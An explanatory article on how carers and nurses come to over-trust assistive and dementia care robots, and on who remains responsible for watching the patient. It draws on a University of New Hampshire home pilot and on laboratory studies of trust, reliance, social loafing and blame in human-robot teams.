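# Over-trust in assistive robots: who is responsible for watching the patient

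## What it means to leave watching a patient to a robot

Assistive robots help patients, older or disabled people, and their carers with daily living. They may remind a person to take a tablet, warn that the oven is still on, or call a relative when someone gets out of bed at night. Part of that work is monitoring, which means watching a person's condition and surroundings, noticing when something is wrong, and getting someone to act. When a robot takes on some of the monitoring, the people around it have to judge how much of their own watching they can stop, and they often do so without discussing it. If they trust the robot more than its abilities and risk of failure warrant, they over-trust it, and nobody may notice when it fails. They can also under-trust it, giving it less trust than its abilities warrant, in which case they ignore its warnings and it saves them no work.

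Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, live in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and also has dementia. Brenda, who has disabilities herself and uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a robot that now does some of this work in a trial run by a University of New Hampshire laboratory. The couple call it Robbie. It is a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that Hello Robot makes and sells for nearly $30,000. Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room and prompts Brian to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. The care protocol on the couple's wall includes exercise instructions, meal and medicine reminders, an evening routine, and washing prompts that start only once Brian has entered the bathroom.

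Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave her husband for too long. Now she fetches them herself, or goes to a mahjong game. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she told O'Brien. (A retelling in GOOD has her away for "several hours"; O'Brien gives no length of time.)

Going by the protocol, Brenda has handed over the reminding, which she says freed her from hours of work a day. Her remark covers more than that. Taking care of Brian would include noticing that he has fallen, looks ill, or has put a metal dish in the microwave. O'Brien lists nothing like this among Robbie's duties and doesn't mention any message to Brenda if Brian ignores a prompt. The robot may have such functions, but someone who heard only her remark would think it did much more than the duties listed on the wall.

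Few households rely on a robot to watch a patient yet. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes the University of New Hampshire's pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the robot's technical development, calls it "a research prototype maintained by graduate students, not a consumer-ready product" in the article. The university's latest announcement, *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026), reports positive feedback from participants and carers but gives no figures. *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) describes a different trial, which put a robot that leads cognitive therapy sessions into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, and relatives often had to help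 start them. WORLD's *A robot for grandma* reports that Washington state will pay for a simpler device, the tabletop companion robot ElliQ, for eligible people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes.

### Sensing, interpreting, alerting, acting

Monitoring a patient has four steps, and a robot may do only some of them. Something has to sense the state of the person or the room, and something has to interpret the reading to decide whether there is a problem. Then someone has to receive an alert, and someone has to act on it.

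The New Hampshire team's original plan shows all four. *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People*, the announcement of the grant behind the project, gives the example of a missed dose of medicine. A sensor near the pill bottle registers that the bottle has not moved. The system infers that the patient has not taken the medicine. The robot speaks a reminder, and if a few reminders bring no response, it alerts a carer who is elsewhere. The patient then takes the pill, or the carer steps in.

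Current robots do sensing more fully than any other step, but only where someone has installed a sensor. The New Hampshire system uses cameras, motion detectors and door sensors. Families can decline the cameras, and the team is looking at wearable devices as a substitute.

A robot watching a patient interprets less than it appears to. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026) followed two of the project's households, each of which had the robot for at least three months. A poster by Downs on the same work describes the rule for the microwave. If the person stands in front of it for a set number of seconds, the system counts this as confusion, and the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use the machine. Standing still is taken as a sign of confusion, just as an unmoved bottle is taken as a sign of a missed dose. Both are sensible guesses,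 but either can be wrong. A man can pick up the bottle and put it down again without swallowing anything. A wife in the same room would probably see that. She would also see things nobody had written a rule for, which is a good part of what a human watcher contributes.

The robot can prompt Brian, the patient, to do something, or message Brenda, the carer, to tell her that he has not done it. The message to Brenda matters most when she is out, and it is harder to get right. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to recognise which cases of disorientation warranted involving a caregiver, rather than send a message every time. To do this, the robot has to interpret each case correctly. Seven participants also thought that whether a household keeps or abandons such a system depends heavily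 on how much of it the caregiver will tolerate.

Today's robots take very little action. The Stretch 4 has a gripper that can pick up a water bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw. The photograph with O'Brien's report shows an engineer operating a Stretch from behind as it brings a drink to a member of the laboratory. In its September announcement, the University of New Hampshire claims that the robot "ensures" that people comply with its prompts, but does not explain how. A robot can repeat a prompt, check a sensor and call a relative. These steps may well make Brian more likely to take his pill, but they don't ensure that he does.

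### The robot prompts, the person acts

Robots leave the last step to people partly because their hands are weak and partly because designers choose to, following a principle that social care calls reablement. *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon's guidance for people who build and assess care robots, defines it as the drive to "support people to do rather than doing to / for people". Her example is the Care-O-Bot, a mobile robot for the home that reminds its user about medicine but does not administer it. If someone has left the oven on, the robot alerts the user, who goes to the kitchen and turns it off.

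The Marquis home shows the benefit of prompting a patient instead of doing the task for him. Brian told O'Brien that he could not remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the prompts "just really kind of set me free almost". He still washes himself, and a machine that did it for him would take away that ability.

Menon describes a drawback of reablement, which is that every safety task now depends partly on the user, whom the robot doesn't control. Even a perfect oven alarm doesn't help if the user stays in the armchair, so safety depends on how willing the user is to engage with the robot. Menon ties that willingness to the robot's social credibility, meaning how well it follows the social norms of the place where it works, and cites an experiment in support.

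Relying on a robot is riskier when the patient has dementia, because the person who must complete the safety action has failing memory and judgement that will keep getting worse. One response is to vary the amount of help. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot for managing medicines that borrows its method from occupational therapy. Besides spoken reminders and reassurance, it can offer step-by-step instruction, pictures on a screen, pointing, and shared control of the task. Its designers tried it with healthy adults and with people involved in dementia care, so the evaluation concerns whether the help is clear and appropriate and does not show whether a confused person would take the right pill.

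Too much help also does harm. One man in the New Hampshire pilots asked for a daily reminder to wear proper shoes on his walks, and later found it intrusive. Jing Wang, a nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, told Sanborn that the reminder was starting to affect his sense of independence. He felt he already knew how to put on his shoes. A timed reminder cannot judge whether he was right, so a carer has to.

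### Having the job and answering for it

"Who is responsible for watching Brian?" has at least three meanings, and the answers can differ.

Responsibility for watching a patient can mean three things. Task responsibility is having the job of watching, as a nurse does who must check a room every two hours. Causal responsibility is having brought about a result through an act or failure. Accountability is having to answer for the result, morally, professionally or in law.

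Suppose a robot has the job of reminding a man to take his heart medicine. The battery in the sensor by the pill bottle runs flat, no reminder comes, and he misses his medicine for three days. The sensor failure is one cause, and his wife's decision to stop counting the tablets may be another. People would expect an explanation from his wife, the team that installed the system, and the manufacturer, but not from the robot.

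People commonly give jobs to things that cannot answer for how they do them, such as smoke detectors. Before Robbie, the Marquises had two service dogs. A service dog's job is demanding, and its trainers and owner answer for how well the dog does it. To be accountable, someone must be able to give reasons, accept blame, make amends, and change their conduct because they see that it was wrong. A robot has no professional licence to lose and no money to pay damages. If engineers correct its software after an accident, they are the ones who have responded to the criticism. A robot that adjusts its own behaviour after an error is still only being corrected, as a thermostat is.

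The task of watching a patient can therefore pass to a robot while accountability stays with people, some of whom have stopped watching because the robot has the task. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop, lists this among the field's unsettled problems. It calls for work on who holds which roles and responsibilities around a robot, on designs that make it possible to allocate accountability, and on how liability law should distribute the risk.

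People ascribe responsibility for a task when they treat someone or something as the one whose job it is. They seldom announce that they are handing the task over, but they may do so in words, as Brenda did, or just by going out. They may also hand over only part of it. Sajay Arthanat, the occupational therapist who leads the New Hampshire project with Begum, said in an interview that GOOD quotes that the goal was "complementary care", not replacing a human caregiver. Downs likewise credits a "hybrid delivery of care" with easing carers' sense of burden, though this is a preliminary finding from two households. Hybrid care needs a clear division between the caregiver's tasks and the robot's. Experiments on people who share a task with a robot suggest that this division easily becomes unclear.

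### Too much trust and too little

Researchers define over-trust in two main ways. The first comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on. It defines trust as the attitude that another agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Over-trust is "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities". Lee and See call trust that falls short of those capabilities distrust, which means the same as under-trust.

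In a column for Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard define over-trust as misunderstanding the risk of an action because one underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Either error lowers a person's estimate of the expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

The two accounts mostly count the same people as over-trusting, but they differ on someone who knows the machine well and misjudges the stakes. A daughter who has kept a log might know that her father's fall alarm misses one fall in twenty. Her trust matches the alarm's capability, so by Lee and See's measure she does not over-trust it. But she expects a fall to cause only bruises, when her father has brittle bones and could lie on the floor all night. By Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's measure, she over-trusts the alarm. Their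 measure is more useful for care, because the same robot with the same error rate may be good enough to remind a man about his shoes but not nearly good enough to monitor his heart.

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions. Robbie might deserve a great deal of trust as a reminder service and none as a fall detector. Months of punctual lunch prompts are good evidence of reliable reminders but not of reliable fall detection, yet the phrase "take care of him" doesn't distinguish between the two.

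They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour that trust does not fully determine. Workload and lack of time also affect reliance. Brenda wrote to the university because she could not recruit enough home care. A carer in that position might rely on a robot she does not much trust because otherwise she could never leave the apartment. Her trips to the shops are therefore weak evidence of over-trust by themselves. To judge whether she over-trusts Robbie, one would need to know how often it fails, what happens when it does, and what she believes about both.

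Aroyo and colleagues also distinguish over-trust from complacency. A complacent person has become less vigilant, while an over-trusting person actively assumes that the system can do more than it can. The two may look the same to an observer, but they call for different remedies, because explaining the robot's limits better helps only the person who misunderstood them. Aimee Colley, who directs a gerontology centre in Texas, gave WORLD an example that could be either. A son or daughter who is comfortable that the robot is handling things might think, "I don't need to call and check in on her today".

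### Trusting the silence and heeding the alert

People can trust a device that raises alerts in two separate ways. Reliance means assuming that all is well because the device has raised no alert, and compliance means acting when it does raise one. Meyer (2004) named the two in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, after *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had raised the distinction as a possibility.

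One of the New Hampshire households needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. If his wife slept in the next room without checking on him because no alert had sounded, she would be relying on silence. If the alert then sounded and she got up and went to him, she would be complying with it.

She needs some reliance and some compliance. If she didn't rely on the device at all, she would lie awake listening, as she did before, and it would save her no effort. She also has to respond when the alarm sounds, or he could fall despite the warning.

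Either habit can go wrong while the other is sound. She may get up at every alert and still sleep through the night when the sensor has come unplugged, because the device is just as silent then as when her husband is resting. Or the device may never miss an attempt to get up, but go off so often when he merely turns over that she learns to ignore it. The habits do influence each other, since frequent false alarms may make her lose confidence in the device altogether. But how readily she should respond to alerts depends on how often they are correct, while how much she should rely on silence depends on how often he is in fact staying in bed when the device is silent.

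In an invented example, a patient tries to get up on 20 of 1,000 nights. The sensor catches 18 of these attempts and raises a false alert on 49 of the other 980 nights. Of its 67 alerts, 18 are real, or 27 per cent (the positive predictive value). It is silent on 933 nights, and the patient is safely in bed on 931 of them, or 99.8 per cent (the negative predictive value). The second percentage is high mainly because he stays in bed on 98 per cent of nights, with or without a sensor. When he does try to get up, the sensor misses one attempt in ten.

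Making the sensor more sensitive makes it safer for his wife to rely on silence, but she has to respond to more false alerts. If it now catches 19 of the 20 attempts but raises false alerts on 196 quiet nights, silence misleads her once in 1,000 nights instead of twice. She also gets out of bed 215 times, and about one alert in eleven is real. No sensitivity setting eliminates both missed attempts and false alerts. Which error to prefer depends on how much a fall would harm him and how much the broken nights would harm her.

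In the hip-fracture example, the same woman relies and complies. When Brenda Marquis goes out, Brian has to comply with the prompts, while Brenda relies on hearing nothing. Her reliance makes sense only if she would be told when he doesn't comply. The grant announcement described an alert for this, sent to a remote carer after a few unanswered reminders. Without such an alert, a quiet phone could mean either that Brian has eaten his lunch or that he has ignored every prompt to eat it. Even with one, the phone would stay quiet if the internet connection were lost, and Brenda wouldn't know unless the robot normally sent a routine message to confirm that it was still working.

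## Who takes responsibility when a person and a robot share a task

The care protocol on the Marquises' wall lists the robot's jobs. It doesn't cover how responsible Brenda still feels for everything else, or how closely she would look at Brian if she believed the robot had just checked on him. Psychologists and engineers have studied both questions in laboratories, but their subjects were students rather than carers, and the tasks involved boxes of parts, circuit boards and rectangles on a screen rather than a patient.

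### Sharing a job with Chip

Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, ran one of the first controlled experiments on robot co-workers. They asked 292 students to collect parts in a mock depot. Each student read items from a list and took them out of drawers, while a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was, gave directions and carried the bins. For some students Chip was a man. For others he was a robot with a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, or the same robot in an angular silver casing. The written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. The man who played the human Chip also drove the robot by remote control from the next room and spoke for it, using one script throughout.

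To make things go wrong, the experimenters put too few parts of the right colour in one drawer and had Chip send the student to the wrong drawer at one point. After about 20 minutes every pair received the same scores, from 72 to 100 per cent, so everyone had both success and failure to explain. The students then rated on seven-point scales how far the task had been their job, and how much credit and blame Chip deserved.

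Students felt about as responsible beside a robot (4.83 on average) as beside a man (4.81). The robot's appearance made more difference. Students who worked with the human-like robot averaged 4.64 and those with the machine-like one 5.02, a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation. They felt most responsible (5.24) when the robot looked like a machine and the instructions called it a subordinate. Students also gave the human-like robot more of the credit, though not significantly more of the blame.

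Students took almost as much responsibility with a robot supervisor (4.74 on average) as with a robot subordinate (4.94), a difference that chance could explain. Hinds and colleagues had expected a supervisor to take some of the responsibility off the student. Students blamed robot supervisors more (3.83) than robot peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13), and gave them less credit. The supervisor had a title but no more skill than the other robots, which may be why students resented it. The finding stated in the title of a later study, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, fits this pattern.

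Hinds and colleagues also coded videotapes of the sessions for reliance, or whether students consulted Chip when something odd came up. Reliance was almost unrelated to how responsible students felt (a correlation of −0.06). A student could rely heavily on Chip and still regard the work as her own. Similarly, a carer who goes out and leaves a robot in charge of lunch may feel as responsible as before.

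The experiment has some weaknesses as a guide to care. Passers-by in a pilot test rated the human-like robot only 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness, compared with 2.90 for the other robot. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected that someone was controlling it, although excluding them did not change the pattern of results. The stakes were also low, since a shortage of bright green connectors would not hurt anyone. More importantly, Hinds and colleagues measured how responsible people felt but did not test whether those who felt more responsible were better at catching errors.

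### Looking without noticing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, measured how many errors people caught. At the Technical University of Berlin, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry until the student moved a small clear window over them with the mouse, so the program could record how much of each board a student had uncovered and how long it took.

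About half the students worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking the work of a robot arm called Panda. They had watched it pass a camera over a tray of boards, and they could hear it moving behind a partition. In fact, Panda inspected nothing, and the experimenters supplied the red marks attributed to it. Over about 90 minutes, all the students saw the same 320 pictures, which were split into four blocks and contained 96 defects. Panda's marks showed every defect in the first three blocks, but five defects in the fourth had no mark.

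Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered around 90 per cent of each board and took about the same time. Both groups later said they had put in a lot of effort, done a good job and felt responsible for the task, with no significant difference between them.

The result is suggestive rather than firm because it rests on five defects per person and a small sample. Cymek and colleagues report a probability of .029 that chance would produce such a gap, but their test statistic gives a figure that low only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about .07. The one-sided test is defensible because they predicted the direction in advance, but a larger replication would be more informative than either figure.

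The experiment also does not show that adding a robot made inspection worse. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks alone, each human-robot pair found about 94, whereas a student working alone caught roughly 80 per cent, or 77. If the students paired with Panda had been as attentive as those working alone, the pair's total would have been about 95. That difference of one defect matters because it falls among the defects the robot missed, which the human is there to catch.

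The students searched as much of the board for as long, but found less. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they kept up the hand movements while giving less thought to what the window revealed. They draw on earlier work by Manzey and colleagues (2012), whose participants called up the information they needed to catch an automated assistant's error, failed to catch it, and afterwards could not say what the information had been. In another study, by Sarter and colleagues (2007), most pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight. Someone in this state clearly remembers looking but has no memory of what she failed to notice, so she can judge her effort only by the fact that she looked.

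A wife may look in on her husband as often as she did before the robot came but notice less when she does. Neither her own report nor a log of her visits can show whether this has happened. A better test would be to switch off a sensor, with a safeguard in place, and time how long she takes to notice.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The psychological term "diffusion of responsibility", as Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) define it in *The Development of Overtrust*, means that a person is less likely to take responsibility for acting, or for failing to act, when others are present. They raise the possibility that the "other" could be a robot. *Check the box!*, a study of software that helps select job candidates, treats diffusion as something that does occur between people and automatic systems, with people unknowingly handing part of their responsibility to the system.

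Cymek and colleagues set out to find a related effect called social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. In the research on human teams that they review, loafing increases when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a co-worker performs well, when team members duplicate each other's efforts, and when the task seems to have little value. A night check on a sleeping resident, an hour after a reliable robot has made the same check, meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, since few carers think a resident's safety is unimportant.

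Diffusion concerns whose job people think a task is, while loafing concerns how hard they work at it. The Berlin students said that the job was theirs and that they had worked hard, so by their own account neither had happened. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found the opposite. People who filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot tended to report less effort than when they worked alone, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. Together, the two studies give little reason to treat how hard people feel they worked as a measure of how well they performed.

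The students working after Panda may have missed defects for a reason other than a shift of responsibility. By the fourth block, they had seen 240 pictures without a single unmarked defect, while the students working alone had spent an hour finding defects. The students working after Panda therefore had less practice at spotting a defect unaided, and good reason to expect none. People who search for something rare might miss it more often whether or not they have a partner. Separating the two explanations would require a third group that worked alone on boards with equally rare defects. The distinction affects the remedy, since reminding a carer that she is still responsible for the patient won't help much if she misses a problem because nothing has gone wrong for six months.

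### The nurse's share of the decision

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much difference a person makes to what happens. Feelings of responsibility and detection rates do not measure this. The paper's main example is autonomous weapons, where governments promise to keep a human in the loop, but the calculation works for any system that advises a person who then acts. It measures only causal responsibility, not whose job the task was or who should answer for the result.

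Take a robot that checks on a patient at intervals and each time either raises an alert or stays silent. Call its output Y. A nurse then either goes to the patient or stays where she is; call her action Z. Someone who knew how often she goes, but nothing about the robot, would be uncertain what she would do next. Telling him whether the robot had raised an alert would remove some of that uncertainty. The rest must come from the nurse: what she saw through the door, what she knows of the patient, how tired she is. Douer and Meyer define her responsibility as the fraction that remains:

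Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a set of possible actions with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the nurse's action before the robot's action is known, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known.

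In an invented example, the robot raises an alert on 20 per cent of checks. The nurse goes to the patient on 90 per cent of alerts, and on 5 per cent of checks without an alert because something else worries her. She therefore goes on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 of all checks. The entropy of this 22 to 78 split is 0.760 bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits after an alert, when the split is 90 to 10, and 0.286 bits when there is no alert and the split is 5 to 95. The average, weighted by how often each case happens, is 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.323 bits. Her share of the responsibility is 0.323 / 0.760, or about 0.42.

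If she went whenever the robot gave an alert and at no other time, an observer could predict her actions exactly from the robot's output. No uncertainty would remain, so her share would be 0. The table compares her with three colleagues who work with the same robot.

| How the nurse responds | Goes on alerts | Goes on silences | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the alert with her own judgement | 90% | 5% | 0.42 |
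| Always obeys the robot | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Is too busy to answer many alerts | 60% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Takes no notice of the robot | 22% | 22% | 1 |

A high share does not necessarily mean good care, as the third row shows. The busy nurse leaves two in five alerts unanswered, and her share rises because her actions no longer reliably follow the robot's. The nurse in the last row gets the maximum share even if she decides when to visit by tossing a weighted coin. A low share does not prove neglect either. A nurse who studied the patient's chart after every check and always reached the same conclusion as the robot would have a share of 0, the same as a colleague who obeyed it without looking at anything. The formula is undefined for a nurse who visits on every check whatever the robot does, because her action has no uncertainty to divide and the calculation becomes 0 / 0.

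The figure does show that a person can make every final decision and contribute almost nothing to the pattern of outcomes. Douer and Meyer conclude from their weapons example that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human often contributes little even when she has major functions. The same would be true in a care home that required a nurse to approve each of a robot's recommendations, if she had no information of her own and approved them all.

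The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time. Its prediction of the ideal share of responsibility also assumes that the person knows how good the automation is and uses it optimally. A ward seldom meets these conditions, because patients deteriorate, staff change shifts, and few nurses know a device's error rate. The share is also an average over many checks, so a nurse whose share is 0.05 over a year may still have determined the outcome on the one night when she checked a patient without an alert.

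### When people keep too much

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first of two experiments, 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and the students judged from its height whether it was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green square showed the verdict of an automatic classifier. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

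The experimenters controlled how well a student did at the task by changing how far the heights overlapped. They gave every student two classifiers in turn, one that was right 69 per cent of the time and another that was right 87 per cent. For each pairing, they calculated the share of the decision an ideal student would keep and compared it with the share students actually kept.

| Student's own ability | Classifier's ability | Ideal share | Actual share |
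|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four results are fairly close to the prediction. The exception is the students who were poor at the visual task but had a good classifier. They should have left nearly all of the decision to the classifier, but they kept almost half of it for themselves. As a result, they performed worse than the classifier alone, and would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the coloured square. Keeping responsibility is not always the safe choice. A carer who overrules a good fall detector after a glance from the doorway may leave the patient worse off.

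The Berlin students checked a robot's work too little, whereas the Tel Aviv students gave too little weight to a classifier's advice. This might be because the two groups saw different amounts of evidence about the machine's mistakes. The Tel Aviv students learned after each decision whether they had been right, and could see that even the better classifier was wrong on about one item in eight. The Berlin students got no feedback and saw no mistakes for an hour. A monitoring robot in a home is closer to the Berlin case. Everyone notices its false alerts, but when it misses a problem there is no alert, and the problem may stay unknown until someone finds the patient.

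Douer and Meyer also asked the students how responsible they felt. The students used a seven-point scale to rate statements about how much they had relied on the classifier and what it had contributed, and one about whether a human who uses such a system remains responsible for the result. Across the two experiments, the ratings correlated strongly with the model's predictions. People seem to notice when a machine is doing most of the work. But a strong correlation shows only that the ratings and predictions rise and fall together, so people could still consistently overestimate or underestimate their share.

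### Blame from people who were not there

People sometimes blame a person for an accident she had no fair chance to prevent. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* found this when participants rated the driver, the car and the manufacturer, each from 0 to 100. A relative who is supposed to supervise a care robot is in a similar position to the driver, because she has a duty to step in but may get no usable warning that she needs to.

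How people describe the robot seems to shift the blame. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how a robot's autonomy affects the credit and blame people give it. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, they found that an autonomous robot received more of both, even when its autonomous behaviour contributed nothing directly to the task. That account calls for some caution because it also says Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one, although the two scores in the Chip experiment, 3.39 and 3.30, did not differ significantly.

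Furlough, Stokes and Gillan reached a compatible result in *Attributing Blame to Robots*. According to a summary by NC State, their university, people who were told that a robot was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it usually blamed the robot for an error. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that participants thought the supervisor of a supervised robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one. People could therefore blame a carer more if the brochure calls the robot "supervised" than if it calls it "autonomous", even though her ability to prevent an error is the same.

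The results are mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents* cites one experiment in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging a stranger in a short story, and a family that has lived with a robot for a year may well judge responsibility differently.

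Calling a robot autonomous may also affect blame without affecting behaviour. For *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues invited 33 people to a house where a humanoid robot called Pepper asked them to do several things, including feeding an absent friend's cat. They told 16 visitors that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it, though a person controlled it in both cases. Thirteen visitors in the first group and 11 in the second filled the cat's bowl, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere, but not as significantly more reliable or capable. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, and it measured trust rather than responsibility.

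### From circuit boards to patients

The Berlin task resembles double-checking in care fairly well. When a hospital robot makes its round and a nurse then makes hers, the nurse is the second inspector, and the experiment gives some reason to expect that she will miss more of what the robot missed. Linda Onnasch, who co-wrote the study, thinks the laboratory results may understate the problem. In an interview for Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, she predicted a much greater loss of motivation over longer shifts, where the work is routine and staff get little feedback. That is an informed guess, since the experiment lasted an hour and a half. But the students also knew that researchers would look at their results, while most people checking a sleeping patient at night don't expect anyone to review their work.

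Home care often has no second inspection. The Berlin students had to search every board, whatever Panda had marked, but when Brenda Marquis is out, she does not check unless somebody calls her. She has given up the check itself, and we can learn little about that from a study of how well people carry out a check they are still making.

Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday during which a robot at home would feed their beloved cat. Each day they could go on an excursion, out of reach of a telephone, or make a dull drive to another village to check whether the cat had eaten and call for help if it had not. The robot worked almost perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. Anyone who chose the excursion on all three days lost the cat. Trust rose quickly as the successful feedings accumulated, and people checked less.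 Seeing a demonstration of the robot's skill or reading other owners' reports had little or only a brief effect.

Unlike the circuit-board task, this experiment involves a creature that needs care, a downside to checking, and failures that people discover only by checking. Participants cut back on checks, which was sensible because a robot that has fed a cat for 20 days will probably feed it on the 21st. But both the cat and the safari were imaginary. Someone whose husband has already fallen twice may check far more often than these participants did, or far less often if she is exhausted.

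Emergencies in care are also rarer than the defects in these experiments, which probably makes the problem worse. In the Tel Aviv experiment 40 per cent of the items were defective, and in Berlin about one board in four had a fault. A monitored patient may go weeks without an emergency, and a robot may go much longer without missing one. If the Berlin students grew less attentive because unmarked defects had become so unusual, a carer has far more time to grow inattentive for the same reason.

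A wife watching over her husband has more reason to stay alert, because people loaf less when they value the task, and she values his safety more than a student in an experiment values a capacitor. A registered nurse also knows that she may have to explain what she did. None of these experiments can measure how far love or professional duty would offset the effect of months of uneventful nights. Caring may not be enough, since the airline pilots who looked at the wrong mode without noticing it had every reason to care about the flight.

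Almost all the experiments involve one person and one machine. A care home has day and night staff, a manager, relatives who call, and a company that services the robot, and each of them can assume that someone else is monitoring the robot. At home, the patient can make the same kind of assumption. Brian Marquis could assume that Brenda is keeping track of his drinks while she assumes that the robot is.

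## When users trust a care robot too much

If a household relies on a robot for medicine reminders, one of them will eventually contradict what someone remembers. That person then has to decide which to believe, often with nobody else to ask. Someone who follows the robot despite good reason to doubt it is trusting it more than its abilities justify, and an error in the schedule can then lead to a wrong dose. Most of the several experiments that seem to show people doing this show something weaker, because it is hard to design a test in which following the robot is clearly a mistake.

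### Four o'clock or five o'clock

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a video of a disagreement between a robot and its user. The participants were 41 on average, and the video was filmed from the point of view of a fictional user at home. The user returns from a mindfulness session and asks a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, to record it. The robot does so, then announces that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers the time as 5 PM.

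The video came in four versions, each with 43 to 45 viewers. In two of them, the robot answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and entries from its records, and in the other two it only stated the time. Within each pair, one robot was sociable, greeting the user, recalling earlier conversations, showing empathy and gesturing as it spoke, while the other gave only the necessary information. The viewers then imagined being the user and chose whether and when to take the medicine.

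The robot's time was chosen by 113 people and the other time by 53. One person would have taken nothing, and nine gave some other answer. Neither the explanation nor the sociable manner made a significant difference. Among people who chose one of the two times, 73 per cent followed the robot that gave no explanation and 63 per cent followed the one that did. Chance could account for that gap, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the explanation could have changed the share who followed the robot by anything from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 3.

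The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. The table shows the four most common answers, the share of viewers who gave each one, and how many of those viewers chose the robot's time.

| Most likely cause of the mismatch | No explanation | Full explanation | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for example by misremembering | 50% | 22% | 55 of 63 |
| The robot | 20% | 19% | 16 of 35 |
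| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 12 of 35 |
| A clock change | 13% | 6% | 10 of 16 |

The shift in blame is less impressive than it looks, because the robot's explanation mentioned an iPad and the family sharing account, which nearly gave viewers the answer that 35 per cent of them then wrote down. The figures for the robot that gave no explanation are more worrying for care, since half the viewers blamed the user for the mismatch. A man with dementia is often told he has forgotten something, so if his grandson accidentally changes the schedule, he and his wife may both blame the mismatch on his memory.

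### Reasons to follow the robot

Wang and colleagues see a tendency to over-trust in the last column of figures. Of the 35 people who blamed the robot, 16 still chose the robot's time, as did 12 of the 35 who thought someone had changed its information. The researchers suggest mental laziness as one possible reason, since accepting an instruction takes less effort than questioning it.

The same column can also be read more kindly, as showing that people responded to suspicion roughly as sensible people should. Among those who blamed the user's memory, 87 per cent followed the robot, compared with 40 per cent of those who suspected the robot or another person.

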